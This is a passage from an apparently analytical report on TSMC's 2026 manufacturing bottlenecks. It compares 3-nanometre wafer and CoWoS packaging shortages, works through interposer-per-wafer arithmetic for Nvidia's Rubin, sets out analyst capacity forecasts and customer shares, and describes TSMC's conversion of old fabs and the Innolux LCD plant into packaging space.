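He gave AI as the reason. Another analyst, Haas Liu of Bank of America, described 3-nanometre chips as severely undersupplied. Phones, cars and server processors also use the 3-nanometre process, as do some of the base dies in HBM stacks. A shortage of 3-nanometre wafers can therefore reduce the supply of memory as well as processors. The simple formula does not account for this overlap.

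Wafers were probably the main constraint for most AI customers in spring 2026, with packaging close behind. If TSMC had expected packaging to remain the limit for several years, it would have had little reason to break its own rule to make more dies. But the new fabs open in 2027 and 2028, so they reflect the shortages TSMC expected in those years and can't establish what was scarcest in April 2026.

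### Packaging limits customers in July

On 16 July, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked about EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's packaging process. Wei replied that TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He had said nothing so direct about packaging in January or April, and the word "now" suggests that he saw the constraint as recent.

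He also welcomed rival packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That reason is better evidence for the claim than the claim alone, because it implies that at least some customers had dies, or could get them, but had nowhere to package them. If every customer had been waiting for dies, extra packaging from Intel would not have increased TSMC's wafer sales.

Wei had a reason to put it this way. Analysts were asking whether Intel would take business from TSMC, and describing such a loss as relief for an overloaded line is more comfortable than calling it a defeat. But he also had to admit that TSMC was holding back its own customers, which a chief executive would be reluctant to do.

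The same call contains strong evidence of a wafer shortage. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 percent greater than TSMC could supply, which would mean TSMC was meeting 67 to 77 percent of demand. He asked whether the true gap was much higher. Wei declined to give a figure but called the gap "very big". He said the back end was still short of capacity too and that "the gap is bigger", but did not make clear whether he meant bigger than the wafer gap or bigger than before.

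Any such gap depends on what customers say they want, and Wei does not take their forecasts at face value. He said each customer tells him the truth as it sees it, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. If several companies each expect to win the same sales, their combined orders exceed what the market can absorb. This inflates the apparent shortage of both wafers and packaging, so it does not help determine which one held back AI chips.

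Customers' statements in April and Wei's in July can both be right, because customers hold different mixtures of wafers and packaging capacity. For example, one company might have dies for 300,000 accelerators but packaging for only 200,000, while another has dies for 150,000 and packaging for 200,000. The first finishes 200,000 and blames packaging, while the second finishes 150,000 and blames wafers. Together they make 350,000, although they hold dies for 450,000 and packaging for 400,000. They could make 400,000 if the second company gave its spare packaging slots to the first.

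TSMC's accounts also suggest why packaging might have fallen behind between spring and summer. The table's third-quarter figures come from Wallstreetcn's Chinese text of the October call.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Share from high-performance computing, including AI | 61% | 66% | 68% |
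| Share of wafer revenue from 3 nanometres | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Share of wafer revenue from 5 nanometres and below | 61% | 66% | 69% |
| Days of inventory | 80 | 87 | 82 |

Revenue from high-performance computing rose by about 45 percent in two quarters and made up more than nine-tenths of the company's growth. If wafers kept a steady share of total revenue, sales of chips at 5 nanometres and below rose by about 47 percent. At 80 percent a year, the rate Tien gave in May, packaging capacity would have grown by 34 percent over the same six months. The comparison is rough, since newer chips cost more per wafer and many go into phones or server processors that do not need CoWoS. But it shows that TSMC's front end was producing much more well before any of the new fabs opened, and the extra dies needed packaging.

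Inventory is a less helpful guide, because it rises both when dies wait for packaging and when a new process fills a fab with unfinished wafers. It rose by seven days in the second quarter, which TSMC attributed mainly to the start of 2-nanometre production. It fell by five days in the third, which TSMC attributed to higher shipments.

In July, packaging was more likely to be the limit on accelerators, while wafers were more likely to be the limit on server processors. The spread of AI agents had increased demand for server processors because agents run a lot of ordinary software while carrying out long tasks. Wei said TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers between server processors and accelerators. Wafers used for server processors cannot be used for accelerators, so a shortage in one market soon reaches the other.

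It is surprising that packaging became the limit again. Epoch AI estimates that packaging makes up only 15 percent of spending on AI chip components, so an idle packaging line wastes far less money than processors and memory waiting to be packaged. A cautious planner would therefore keep some packaging capacity spare. TSMC evidently had none, either because demand had exceeded its forecasts or because packages had grown in size faster than it expected.

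### Memory, substrates and testers

HBM supply has been tight since the boom began. SK Hynix, its largest maker, said in May 2024 that it had sold all its HBM for that year and nearly all for 2025. In October 2025 it said customers had already taken up its memory output for 2026. Micron, another maker, said in 2024 that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory. As memory companies moved production to HBM, ordinary memory became scarce too, and by January 2026 analysts were asking TSMC whether high memory prices would hurt sales of phones and computers.

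HBM can sell out without being the input that limits accelerator production. Memory makers agree volumes with accelerator companies long in advance, and those companies order enough memory for the accelerators they expect to be able to package. If there is enough packaging capacity for 400,000 accelerators, a memory maker can sell all its HBM for those 400,000 while packaging remains the limit on production.

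For a similar reason, comparing profit margins cannot show whether memory or packaging is scarcer. On the July call, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, when TSMC's was 67.7 percent. Memory prices follow the market, and the memory company's margin reflects ordinary memory as well as HBM. TSMC avoids sudden price increases and allocates scarce capacity by negotiation. Wei said that customers could not survive if he multiplied his prices by four or five. A shortage at TSMC therefore leads to a longer queue.

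In July 2026, Wei described packaging lines too full to meet his customers' demand. If memory had been the scarcest input, some of those lines would have been idle, waiting for HBM. His description is good evidence that memory was not the overall limit at that date, though an individual accelerator company may well have run short of it.

Substrates depend on materials that very few companies make. An insulating film called ABF separates the layers of wiring in the substrate, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of it. The core of the substrate contains woven glass cloth. Large packages need a special grade that expands very little when heated, because ordinary cloth would worsen their warping. Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of this cloth. In January 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that Apple and Qualcomm were competing with AI chip companies for supplies. A shortage of cloth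 could stop packaging just as a shortage of processors could, and it would be harder for TSMC to fix because the company buys its substrates from others. But TSMC's packaging lines were full in July, which suggests that substrates were arriving fast enough.

Testing comes at the end of the process, so a shortage of testers could have limited output even when packaging lines were full. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked why TSMC does not report its packaging spending separately, and Wei brought up testers in his answer. He said some customers' products needed more testers than TSMC had expected and testers were in short supply, so the company was spending more on them. A tester that spends ten minutes on each package can check 144 a day. If a larger, more complicated package takes twenty minutes, the factory needs twice as many testers for the same output. Wei did not say that a lack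 of testers was delaying finished accelerators.

He also told Yu that TSMC buys whatever tools are most needed to clear the current bottleneck, which is sometimes in the front end and sometimes in the back end. The company therefore gives only a broad range for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together, 10 to 20 percent of the capital budget. With a budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, that is between $6 billion and about $13 billion.

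### Wafers again in October

The October call brought more news about wafers than about packaging. In his prepared remarks, Wei announced a second additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn. He moved the start of 3-nanometre production in Arizona slightly earlier, to the third quarter of 2027, and said that annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips would more than double in 2027. In those remarks he mentioned packaging only in a count of new plants in Taiwan that also included wafer fabs.

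Wei said TSMC had also begun to assess factory sites in the United States outside Arizona, including in Texas. The company was in talks with Terafab, a chip-factory project announced by Elon Musk, about using some of its capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory. TSMC would have little reason to consider this if it had enough fabs of its own.

The supply of manufacturing tools had also become a concern. In July Huang had said he foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans. In October he described the supply of equipment as tight, though he said TSMC had prepared by working with its suppliers well in advance. Capital spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third, while the budget for the year stayed the same. Late deliveries could explain the fall, but payments for tools vary a good deal from quarter to quarter.

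When analysts' questions began, Laura Chen listed HBM, ABF, advanced packaging and networking lasers among the shortages that might put chip supply out of step with data-centre construction. To check that risk, TSMC sent teams to look at construction and power supplies at data centres in the United States. Wei reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. If he is right, the limit in October was still somewhere in chip production rather than in the data centres' readiness to use the chips.

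TSMC also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44 percent, from close to 30 percent in January. It was the third increase of the year (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*). No fab begun in 2026 could have contributed, so the difference came from converted lines, better productivity, higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products. The limits on wafers and packaging were less rigid than "sold out" implies. TSMC could raise them by several percentage points in a few months, but not by enough to satisfy its customers.

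This does not contradict what Wei said about packaging in July. TSMC plans new fabs for 2028 because it expects a wafer shortage, while full packaging lines limit the supply of accelerators today. Packaging also expands faster than wafer production. A new wafer fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, whereas TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity every year. If packaging capacity keeps growing by more than 80 percent a year through 2027, as Tien expected, it is likely to overtake the supply of 3-nanometre wafers before the fabs announced in 2026 reach full output.

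## Nvidia's Rubin package and the estimates of CoWoS capacity

Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell (B200 and B300), again increases the package size, so each CoWoS wafer will yield fewer accelerators.

### What a Rubin package contains

Rubin has two 3-nanometre compute dies of about 850 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM4, according to *AI Supply Chain*, a research note from the investment bank Morgan Stanley (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026). Each stack holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 288. The Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, put the package at 5.5 reticles, or about 4,565 square millimetres of interposer.

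Two compute dies and eight memory stacks may not need that much room. Chan and colleagues list the same numbers for the B300, and CoWoS-L interposers covered only 3.5 reticles when production began. Rubin may contain other dies that the note leaves out, or the newspaper's figure may be somewhat high. TSMC was making 5.5-reticle packages in volume by April 2026, so the size is at least feasible.

### How many fit on a wafer

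Suppose that square interposers sit in straight rows on a 300-millimetre wafer whose outer 3 millimetres are unusable. The usable circle then has a radius of 147 millimetres. A row whose outer edge lies y millimetres from the centre can be at most 2√(147² − y²) millimetres long.

At 3.3 reticles, the largest size TSMC offers for CoWoS-S, each interposer is 52.3 millimetres on a side. The middle row can be 289 millimetres long and holds five interposers. The rows directly above and below it hold four each, and the outermost two hold two each, for a total of 17. At 5.5 reticles, each interposer is 67.6 millimetres on a side. Only three useful rows fit, with four interposers in the middle row and three in each of the others, for a total of 10. The same method gives the counts for larger sizes, with the rows moved off-centre where that fits more interposers.

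| Interposer size | Area | Side of a square | Interposers per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,739 mm² | 52.3 mm | 17 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,565 mm² | 67.6 mm | 10 |
| 9 reticles | 7,470 mm² | 86.4 mm | 6 |
| 14 reticles | 11,620 mm² | 107.8 mm | 3 |

TSMC therefore needs about 1.7 times as many wafers to package the same number of accelerators at 5.5 reticles as at 3.3. If it raised its capacity by 70 percent while all its customers moved to the larger size, it would package no more accelerators than before.

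Published counts are lower than these. Chan and colleagues assume 14 packages per wafer for the B300 and 8 for Rubin, a ratio of 1.75. TrendForce, citing the Commercial Times, gave a count of 7 large packages per wafer, "or in some cases as few as 4".

Shape explains much of the difference between 10 and 8. A saw cuts in straight lines across the whole wafer, so the columns have to line up as well as the rows, which reduces the count for squares from 10 to 9. Real interposers also tend to be oblong, and Hou and colleagues estimate that the longer side is 75 to 85 millimetres at about this size. A rectangle of 80 by 57 millimetres has the same area as the square, but only 8 fit on a regular grid. Losing one more position, for example to test structures, would leave 7.

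A count of 4 per wafer is too low for interposers of 5.5 reticles, which would cover only about a quarter of the wafer, but it fits a much larger package. In September 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that one of Intel's EMIB-T panels yields 16 packages of 9 reticles, about four times as many as a CoWoS wafer, according to *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. That implies about 4 packages of that size per CoWoS wafer. The Commercial Times probably meant 7 packages per wafer for Rubin and 4 for larger future packages.

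Supply forecasts depend heavily on the assumed number of packages per wafer. Chan and colleagues expected Nvidia to use 260,000 CoWoS wafers for Rubin in 2026. At 8 packages per wafer, that makes 2.08 million accelerators. At 10 it would make 2.6 million, and at 4 it would make 1.04 million. Their figure of 2.08 million does not account for scrapped packages, and a yield of 98 percent would reduce it to about 2.04 million.

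By the same note's figures, Rubin needs about three-quarters more packaging work per processor wafer than the B300. For the B300, the analysts match 433,000 wafers of compute dies with 390,000 wafers of CoWoS, or 0.9 packaging wafers for each processor wafer. For Rubin, they match 165,000 with 260,000, or 1.6. The increase may help explain why packaging was limiting TSMC's customers by July.

### Packages of 14 reticles

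Chang and Chao reported from TSMC's May 2026 symposium that the 14-reticle package planned for 2028 will hold 20 HBM stacks and the package planned for 2029 will hold 24. At most three 14-reticle interposers fit on a wafer, and only two if the columns have to line up.

A wafer could still deliver at least as much computing power. Two 14-reticle packages, with around ten compute dies in each, would put 20 compute dies and 40 memory stacks on one wafer, compared with 16 compute dies and 64 stacks for eight Rubin packages. The wafer would hold three-quarters fewer accelerators but a quarter more compute dies, so from 2028, compute dies packaged per month will be a better measure of supply than accelerators. Two such interposers would also leave two-thirds of the round wafer empty, which is one reason TSMC is interested in square panels.

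### Outside estimates of monthly capacity

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so every monthly figure is an outside estimate. The estimates for past years agree fairly well. Chan and colleagues put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022, 13,000 at the end of 2023, 32,000 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses ranges from the industry site SemiWiki and TrendForce: 13,000 to 16,000 for the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. *TSMC Supply Tighter than Demand at the Leading Edge* (Brown, 2026) gives roughly 10,000 for 2022 and nearly 70,000 for 2025.

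Forecasts differ more, mainly because analysts kept raising them. Several come from Morgan Stanley, whose changing views appear in Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025), Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) and ifeng's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026). TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈！* (2026) gives the forecast of the Japanese broker Mizuho. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of the market talk that Chen reported in July, gives figures from packaging-equipment makers. *谁在抢CoWoS？* (2026), a Wallstreetcn article on the competition for capacity, collects several estimates.

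| Published | Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley, in Deep News | 120,000–130,000, up from 100,000 | | |
| April 2026 | Morgan Stanley, in Wallstreetcn | | 160,000–170,000 | |
| May 2026 | Chan and colleagues | 120,000 | 165,000 | |
| May 2026 | Brown | Over 130,000–140,000 | | |
| June 2026 | Morgan Stanley, in ifeng | | 200,000 | |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, in TechNews | 140,000, up from 120,000 | | |
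| July 2026 | Equipment makers, in 东方财富网 | Over 130,000, up from 110,000 | About 200,000 at least | |
| July 2026 | *谁在抢CoWoS？* | 120,000–140,000 | 170,000, or 200,000 by year-end | |
| September 2026 | Morgan Stanley, in 金融界 | 130,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |

Most of these figures are year-end rates. The equipment makers considered 200,000 a low target for 2027, and the highest figures discussed in July were 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027.

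The agreement on 130,000 and 200,000 is weaker evidence than it appears from the number of rows. Five of the nine rows come from one bank, and Chan and colleagues attribute their numbers to "Asian supply chain checks" without naming the companies they asked. Other analysts may well be talking to the same suppliers.

The equipment makers' 2027 figure reflected what TSMC had told them about its plans, not firm orders, because in July TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among them. They still ought to know the most, since TSMC cannot add a packaging line without buying tools. Tools take at least seven to nine months from order to shipment, and late deliveries could push some of the increase into 2028.

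Output can also fall short of capacity. For SoIC, the stacking process, Chan and colleagues forecast capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 but production of only 30,000, because new SoIC equipment takes about six months or more to be approved for production. They say CoWoS equipment takes less time, so the gap between CoWoS capacity and output should be smaller.

### Checking the estimates against TSMC's growth rate

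The growth rate Tien gave at the May symposium, more than 80 percent a year through 2027, is the closest thing to an official capacity figure. The capacity it implies depends on the starting year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives the period as 2022 to 2027, but Brown (2026), in *TSMC Symposium*, describes growth above 80 percent "over the next several years", which would start the count in 2026.

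The earlier start fits the estimates much better. Five years of growth at 80 percent would take capacity from 10,000 wafers a month to 189,000 in 2027, close to the estimated 200,000. Starting from 130,000 at the end of 2026, the same rate would give 234,000 a year later and about 420,000 at the end of 2028, far above Morgan Stanley's 260,000.

If growth is measured from 2022, capacity would have to grow 82 percent a year to reach 200,000. Reaching 165,000 would take 75 percent a year, which is slower than the rate TSMC gave. TSMC's statement therefore pointed to the higher figure in mid-May, before Morgan Stanley forecast 200,000 in June. This result depends on the estimate of 2022 capacity, however. Growth of 80 percent a year would lead to 151,000 if TSMC started from 8,000 a month, and to 227,000 if it started from 12,000.

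Another check on the estimates is He's remark that TSMC had nearly doubled its capacity in each of the past three years. Three doublings from 13,000 at the end of 2023 would give 104,000 at the end of 2026, a fifth less than the usual estimate of 130,000. Either the estimates for 2026 are somewhat high or the one for 2023 is somewhat low.

The estimates also imply that growth is slowing:

| Year | Capacity at year-end | Increase |
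|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 | 30% |
| 2024 | 32,000 | 146% |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 119% |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 86% |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 54% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 30% |

If these estimates are right, TSMC can keep its promise of growth averaging 80 percent a year through 2027 while expanding capacity by only 54 percent in 2027. Packaging capacity would then take longer to overtake the supply of 3-nanometre wafers than if it grew at a steady 80 percent. The move to larger interposers would delay this further. If every customer moved from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles at once, TSMC would need 70 percent more CoWoS wafers to package the same number of accelerators, which is more than the 54 percent increase. In practice customers move gradually, and some already use large packages.

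### What CNA's annual totals count

The annual totals that Zuhair relayed from CNA, 1.3 million and 2 million wafers, equal about 108,000 and 167,000 a month. These monthly figures suggest that the totals cover CoWoS alone, although the summary also mentions WMCM and SoIC.

If CoWoS capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averages 100,000, or 1.2 million wafers for the year. A steady rise to 200,000 during 2027 gives an average of 165,000, or 1.98 million. CoWoS alone would then account for almost all of CNA's totals for both years, leaving almost nothing for the other processes. Adding the 60,000 wafers a month expected for WMCM and 30,000 a month of SoIC would bring the 2027 total to about 3.1 million.

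CNA's source may also have multiplied a year-end monthly figure by twelve. The equipment makers' original figure for the end of 2026 was 110,000 a month, and Morgan Stanley's April forecast for 2027 was 160,000 to 170,000 a month. Multiplied by twelve, these would give 1.32 million and about 2 million a year. This again suggests that the source's figures cover CoWoS alone.

Either way, the 54 percent growth that CNA reported no longer conflicts with Tien's 80 percent. CNA was probably giving year-over-year growth, while Tien was averaging over five years.

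### How customers divide the capacity

Morgan Stanley's September estimates, as 金融界 reported them, divide the world's CoWoS wafers as follows. The estimates include wafers that companies other than TSMC process. The shares are calculated from the wafer figures.

| Customer | 2026 wafers | Share | 2027 wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,222,000 | 49% |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 19% |
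| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 345,000 | 14% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| Marvell | 26,000 | 2% | 90,000 | 4% |
| Others | 118,000 | 8% | 188,000 | 7% |
| Total | 1,394,000 | 100% | 2,509,000 | 100% |

Nvidia's estimated share of TSMC's own lines is slightly higher, at about 60 percent. In May, Chan and colleagues expected TSMC to package 1.1 million to 1.2 million wafers in 2026, including 680,000 for Nvidia.

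The table lists the companies that order the packaging, which are not always the ones that use the chips. For example, Broadcom and MediaTek both help Google produce its TPU accelerators. Chan and colleagues estimated that TPUs would use 265,000 wafers in 2026, about 18 percent of their total, which would make Google the second-largest user after Nvidia. In the same estimate, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together account for about 92 percent of the wafers. Epoch AI similarly found that these four companies used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers.

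Epoch AI estimates each company's share from its sales. It divides the company's chip revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, adjusts for inventory, and uses packages per wafer and packaging yield to convert chips into wafers. For example, 1.4 million accelerators at 14 per wafer and a 98 percent yield need about 102,000 wafers. At 16 per wafer, they need about 89,000. Epoch AI assumes that chips are packaged about eight weeks before they ship, so it compares the year's sales with capacity over a slightly earlier period. To reflect the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Its estimates are easier to check than a broker's because it publishes the method, but most of the inputs are guesses about numbers that TSMC and its customers keep secret.

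Brokers' estimates of "demand" look more like estimates of how the available supply will be divided among customers. In May, Chan and colleagues forecast that TSMC's capacity would rise from 70,000 to 120,000 wafers a month during 2026. That would give TSMC 1.14 million wafers for the year, almost exactly what the same note allots to its customers. The bank UBS, cited in *谁在抢CoWoS？*, expected demand for 2.475 million wafers in 2027 and industry capacity rising from 160,000 to 250,000 a month, which works out to 2.46 million for the year. The same article cites an unnamed institution's estimate that capacity will fall about 700,000 wafers short in 2027, which must be based on a larger measure of demand than UBS's.

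DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecast in November that the industry would ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, or 22.3 million. Spread over 1.98 million wafers, that is about 11 accelerators per wafer, compared with an average of about 14 for those that Chan and colleagues list for 2026. Such a fall is plausible as Rubin replaces the B300, so the wafer and chip forecasts are roughly consistent. They would be less consistent if TSMC used many of those wafers for server processors and network chips.

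Forecasts for individual customers are less stable than forecasts of capacity. In July, Morgan Stanley's forecast for AMD was 530,000 wafers, enough to put it ahead of Broadcom, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported in August that the bank expected AMD to gain share in 2027 at Nvidia's expense because AI agents were increasing demand for processors. By September the bank had cut its AMD forecast by 35 percent to 345,000 wafers, partly because suppliers other than TSMC were expanding more slowly than expected. AMD relies on those suppliers for much of the packaging of Venice, its next server processor. Their progress also affects other processor companies. In November, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full and that TSMC was giving priority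 to AI accelerators, which sent orders for server processors to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor.

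## Old plants converted to packaging: 8-inch fabs and the Innolux LCD factory

To reach 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month, TSMC needs clean rooms for its packaging tools, and converting an old factory is faster than building a new one. It has already converted a former LCD factory in Tainan, now called AP8, which may account for more than half of the growth in its CoWoS capacity in 2026. More conversions are expected at its oldest wafer fabs, in Hsinchu, according to press reports, but those fabs will still be making chips in 2027.

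### What Fab 2 and Fab 5 make

Fab 2 is TSMC's only 6-inch fab, and Fab 5 is one of its four 8-inch fabs in Taiwan. Both have made chips from gallium nitride (GaN), which wastes less energy than silicon when switching high voltages, so it is useful in chargers and power supplies. TSMC began making GaN chips on 6-inch wafers in 2014 and on 8-inch wafers in 2021, according to EE Times' *TSMC 6-inch Wafer Fab Exit Affirms Strategy Shift* (2025).

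Chips cost more to make on small wafers. A 6-inch wafer has a quarter of the area of a 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafer and an 8-inch wafer has 44 percent, so each pass through a machine produces far fewer chips. EE Times also cites price competition from Chinese fabs and notes that the Dutch chipmaker NXP plans to close four 8-inch fabs.

TSMC will stop making GaN chips for customers on 31 July 2027, and both fabs are due to close by the end of that year. Customers will get final production schedules and help moving to other fabs or upgrading to 12-inch wafers, according to a Liberty Times report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Phases Out Legacy Production* (2025).

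GaN customers have to leave TSMC altogether because it is giving up the business. One option is Vanguard International Semiconductor, a Taiwanese foundry that has licensed TSMC's GaN process. In a May statement, *台積公司擬出售8.1%世界先進公司股權* (2026), TSMC said it would cut its stake in Vanguard from about 27 percent to 19 percent, and that the sale would not affect the licence or the silicon interposers Vanguard makes for TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Even with the licensed process, customers have to test chips from Vanguard's production lines before they can switch.

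### What will replace them

TSMC has not confirmed that it will use either fab for packaging. It has committed only to the "leading-edge applications" that Wei mentioned in April 2026.

DQ India's *TSMC to exit GaN production by July 2027* relayed a claim from the Chinese news site ijiwei that TSMC would start using Fab 5 for packaging on 1 July 2025, well before the closures. That is hard to reconcile with what Wei said nine months after that date, when he described Fab 5 as a GaN fab that TSMC still planned to wind down. TSMC might have converted a small part of the building early, but a list of 11 TSMC packaging plants in Taiwan that Tom's Hardware published in June 2026 includes only one in Hsinchu, AP1, and does not mention Fab 5.

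DIGITIMES's *TSMC turns legacy fabs into EUV pellicle powerhouse* reports that TSMC is also using old fabs to make pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the masks in its most advanced lithography machines. Wei's phrase would describe pellicles just as well as packaging.

According to the same article, TSMC is expected to consolidate Fabs 3, 5 and 8, all of which are 8-inch fabs. Consolidation could mean moving production between buildings without emptying any of them. Fab 5 is the only one of the three that Wei said TSMC would close.

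### The Innolux factory in Tainan

The Tainan conversion is much better documented. Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, closed its 5.5-generation LCD line at the end of 2023 because it could no longer compete on cost. On 15 August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy the plant for NT$17.14 billion. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC did not say in its stock exchange filing whether it would use the plant for CoWoS or for packaging on square panels. TSMC (2025) now lists the site as Advanced Backend Fab 8.

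DIGITIMES gave the factory's area as about 317,000 square metres, which puts the price at around NT$54,000 per square metre. TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux’s Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) gives 96,000 square metres, but this is probably a unit error, since 317,000 square metres is about 96,000 ping, the Taiwanese unit for floor area.

Both companies benefited from the sale. Innolux expected a profit of about NT$14.7 billion, according to Focus Taiwan, so the plant's book value can't have been much more than NT$2.4 billion. TSMC paid less than the rumoured price of more than NT$20 billion. The purchase price equals 4 to 9 percent of what TSMC budgeted in 2026 for packaging, testing, mask-making and related items. The building was cheap compared with the equipment that goes into it, so the main attraction was speed, the same reason TrendForce (2024)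 gave at the time.

TSMC held an opening ceremony for its AP8 plant on 2 April 2025. The plant would provide CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* reported that about 2,000 machines would be installed between April and the end of the year, or roughly seven a day.

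The date of AP8's first wafer shipments is less clear. In December 2024 the Commercial Times expected small-scale production by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). By March 2025 TrendForce reported that mass production might start in the second half of the year. TSMC has confirmed that it expanded its packaging capacity in Tainan in 2025, but it also has older packaging plants there, so the expansion does not prove that AP8 was already producing.

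As of June 2026, Tom's Hardware expected AP8's capacity to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would be about 31 percent of the 130,000 analysts estimate for all of TSMC. At eight packages per wafer, it would be enough for 320,000 Rubin accelerators a month. If AP8 was producing only small volumes at the end of 2025, it would account for more than half of the 60,000 wafers a month analysts expected TSMC to add during 2026.

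### What carries over and what does not

A closed chip or display factory already has a clean room, a heavy-duty power supply, equipment for purifying water and treating waste, and many of the permits needed to run them. A new plant has to obtain all of these. For example, AP6B, a new packaging building in Zhunan, did not receive its occupancy permit until December 2024, according to TrendForce. At Chiayi, another new site, the discovery of archaeological remains delayed the first building so much that the second overtook it, TrendForce reported.

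The old production tools are mostly useless to the new owner. Innolux's machines handled sheets of glass more than a metre wide. Tools in an 8-inch fab take 200-millimetre wafers, while CoWoS uses 300-millimetre carriers. The robot arms, the chucks that hold the wafer and the process chambers are built for one size, so a 200-millimetre plating machine cannot simply take a larger wafer.

TSMC could in theory make CoWoS wafers on the old 200-millimetre tools, but few large interposers would fit on each wafer. With a 3-millimetre unusable edge, a 200-millimetre wafer holds four square interposers of 5.5 reticles, compared with ten on a 300-millimetre wafer. At 14 reticles, the counts fall to one and three. TSMC would also have to develop and test a second version of the process, and packages will soon be too large for it.

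Old clean rooms are more useful for packaging than for leading-edge chipmaking because packaging is less sensitive to dust. A particle 100 nanometres across can ruin a modern transistor, but it is a twentieth of the width of a 2-micrometre wire in CoWoS-R. LCD factories also make features a few micrometres wide, so their clean rooms are a reasonable starting point. An old clean room suits CoWoS better than SoIC, which tolerates far fewer particles. This fits the plans TrendForce reported in March 2025, which put CoWoS at AP8 and SoIC first at the new plant in Chiayi.

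The structure of the building can still rule out a conversion:

- **Floor loading.** Grinders, plating lines and moulding presses are heavy, and the floor has to support them where the process needs them, not just where the old tools stood.
- **Ceiling height.** Modern 300-millimetre factories move wafers on overhead rails. A batch of 25 bare wafers weighs about 3.2 kilograms, compared with 1.3 kilograms for 200-millimetre wafers, and the carrier box adds several more. Many older fabs relied on people to carry the boxes and may not have room for rails.
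- **Vibration.** Packaging can tolerate more shaking than leading-edge lithography, but a machine placing dies on joints 45 micrometres apart still has to be accurate to within a few micrometres.

Display factories are well suited to conversion because they have large, tall halls for moving glass. TSMC was ready to install tools in Tainan less than eight months after buying the plant, which suggests that the building did not need major structural work. Fab 2 and Fab 5 may be harder to adapt, but TSMC already employs people there who are used to clean-room work.

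Other companies have also turned to old display plants for packaging. Innolux converted an older 3.5-generation plant to package power-management and radio chips on panels, according to the Taipei Times. Innolux can probably keep more of the original glass-handling equipment than TSMC could, because its process uses panels. In 2024 the memory maker Micron was expected to buy two Tainan plants from AUO, another display company, for packaging and testing, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC therefore has competition for the remaining closed LCD factories.

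TSMC can reuse tools as well as buildings if it converts a line that already runs 300-millimetre wafers. In January 2026 TrendForce cited supply-chain sources who said the company was shifting some 40- and 65-nanometre capacity to silicon interposers and bridges, starting with Fab 14. These older processes already suit interposers, but TSMC would still need somewhere to attach the dies, so the shift raises CoWoS output only if interposers or bridges are in short supply.

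### How much time a conversion saves

| Date | Step at AP8 | Months after purchase |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Innolux closes the LCD line | |
| 15 August 2024 | TSMC agrees to buy the plant | 0 |
| April 2025 | Opening ceremony; first tools due | 7–8 |
| Second half of 2025 | Production forecast to start | 10–16 |
| Late 2026 | Capacity forecast to pass 40,000 wafers a month | 26–28 |

According to figures Wei gave on TSMC's April call, a new fab takes two to three years to build and three to five years to reach full output. If the forecast was right, AP8 took a little over two years to reach 40,000 wafers a month. Its first output came, or was due, 10 to 16 months after the purchase, when a new fab would still have been under construction.

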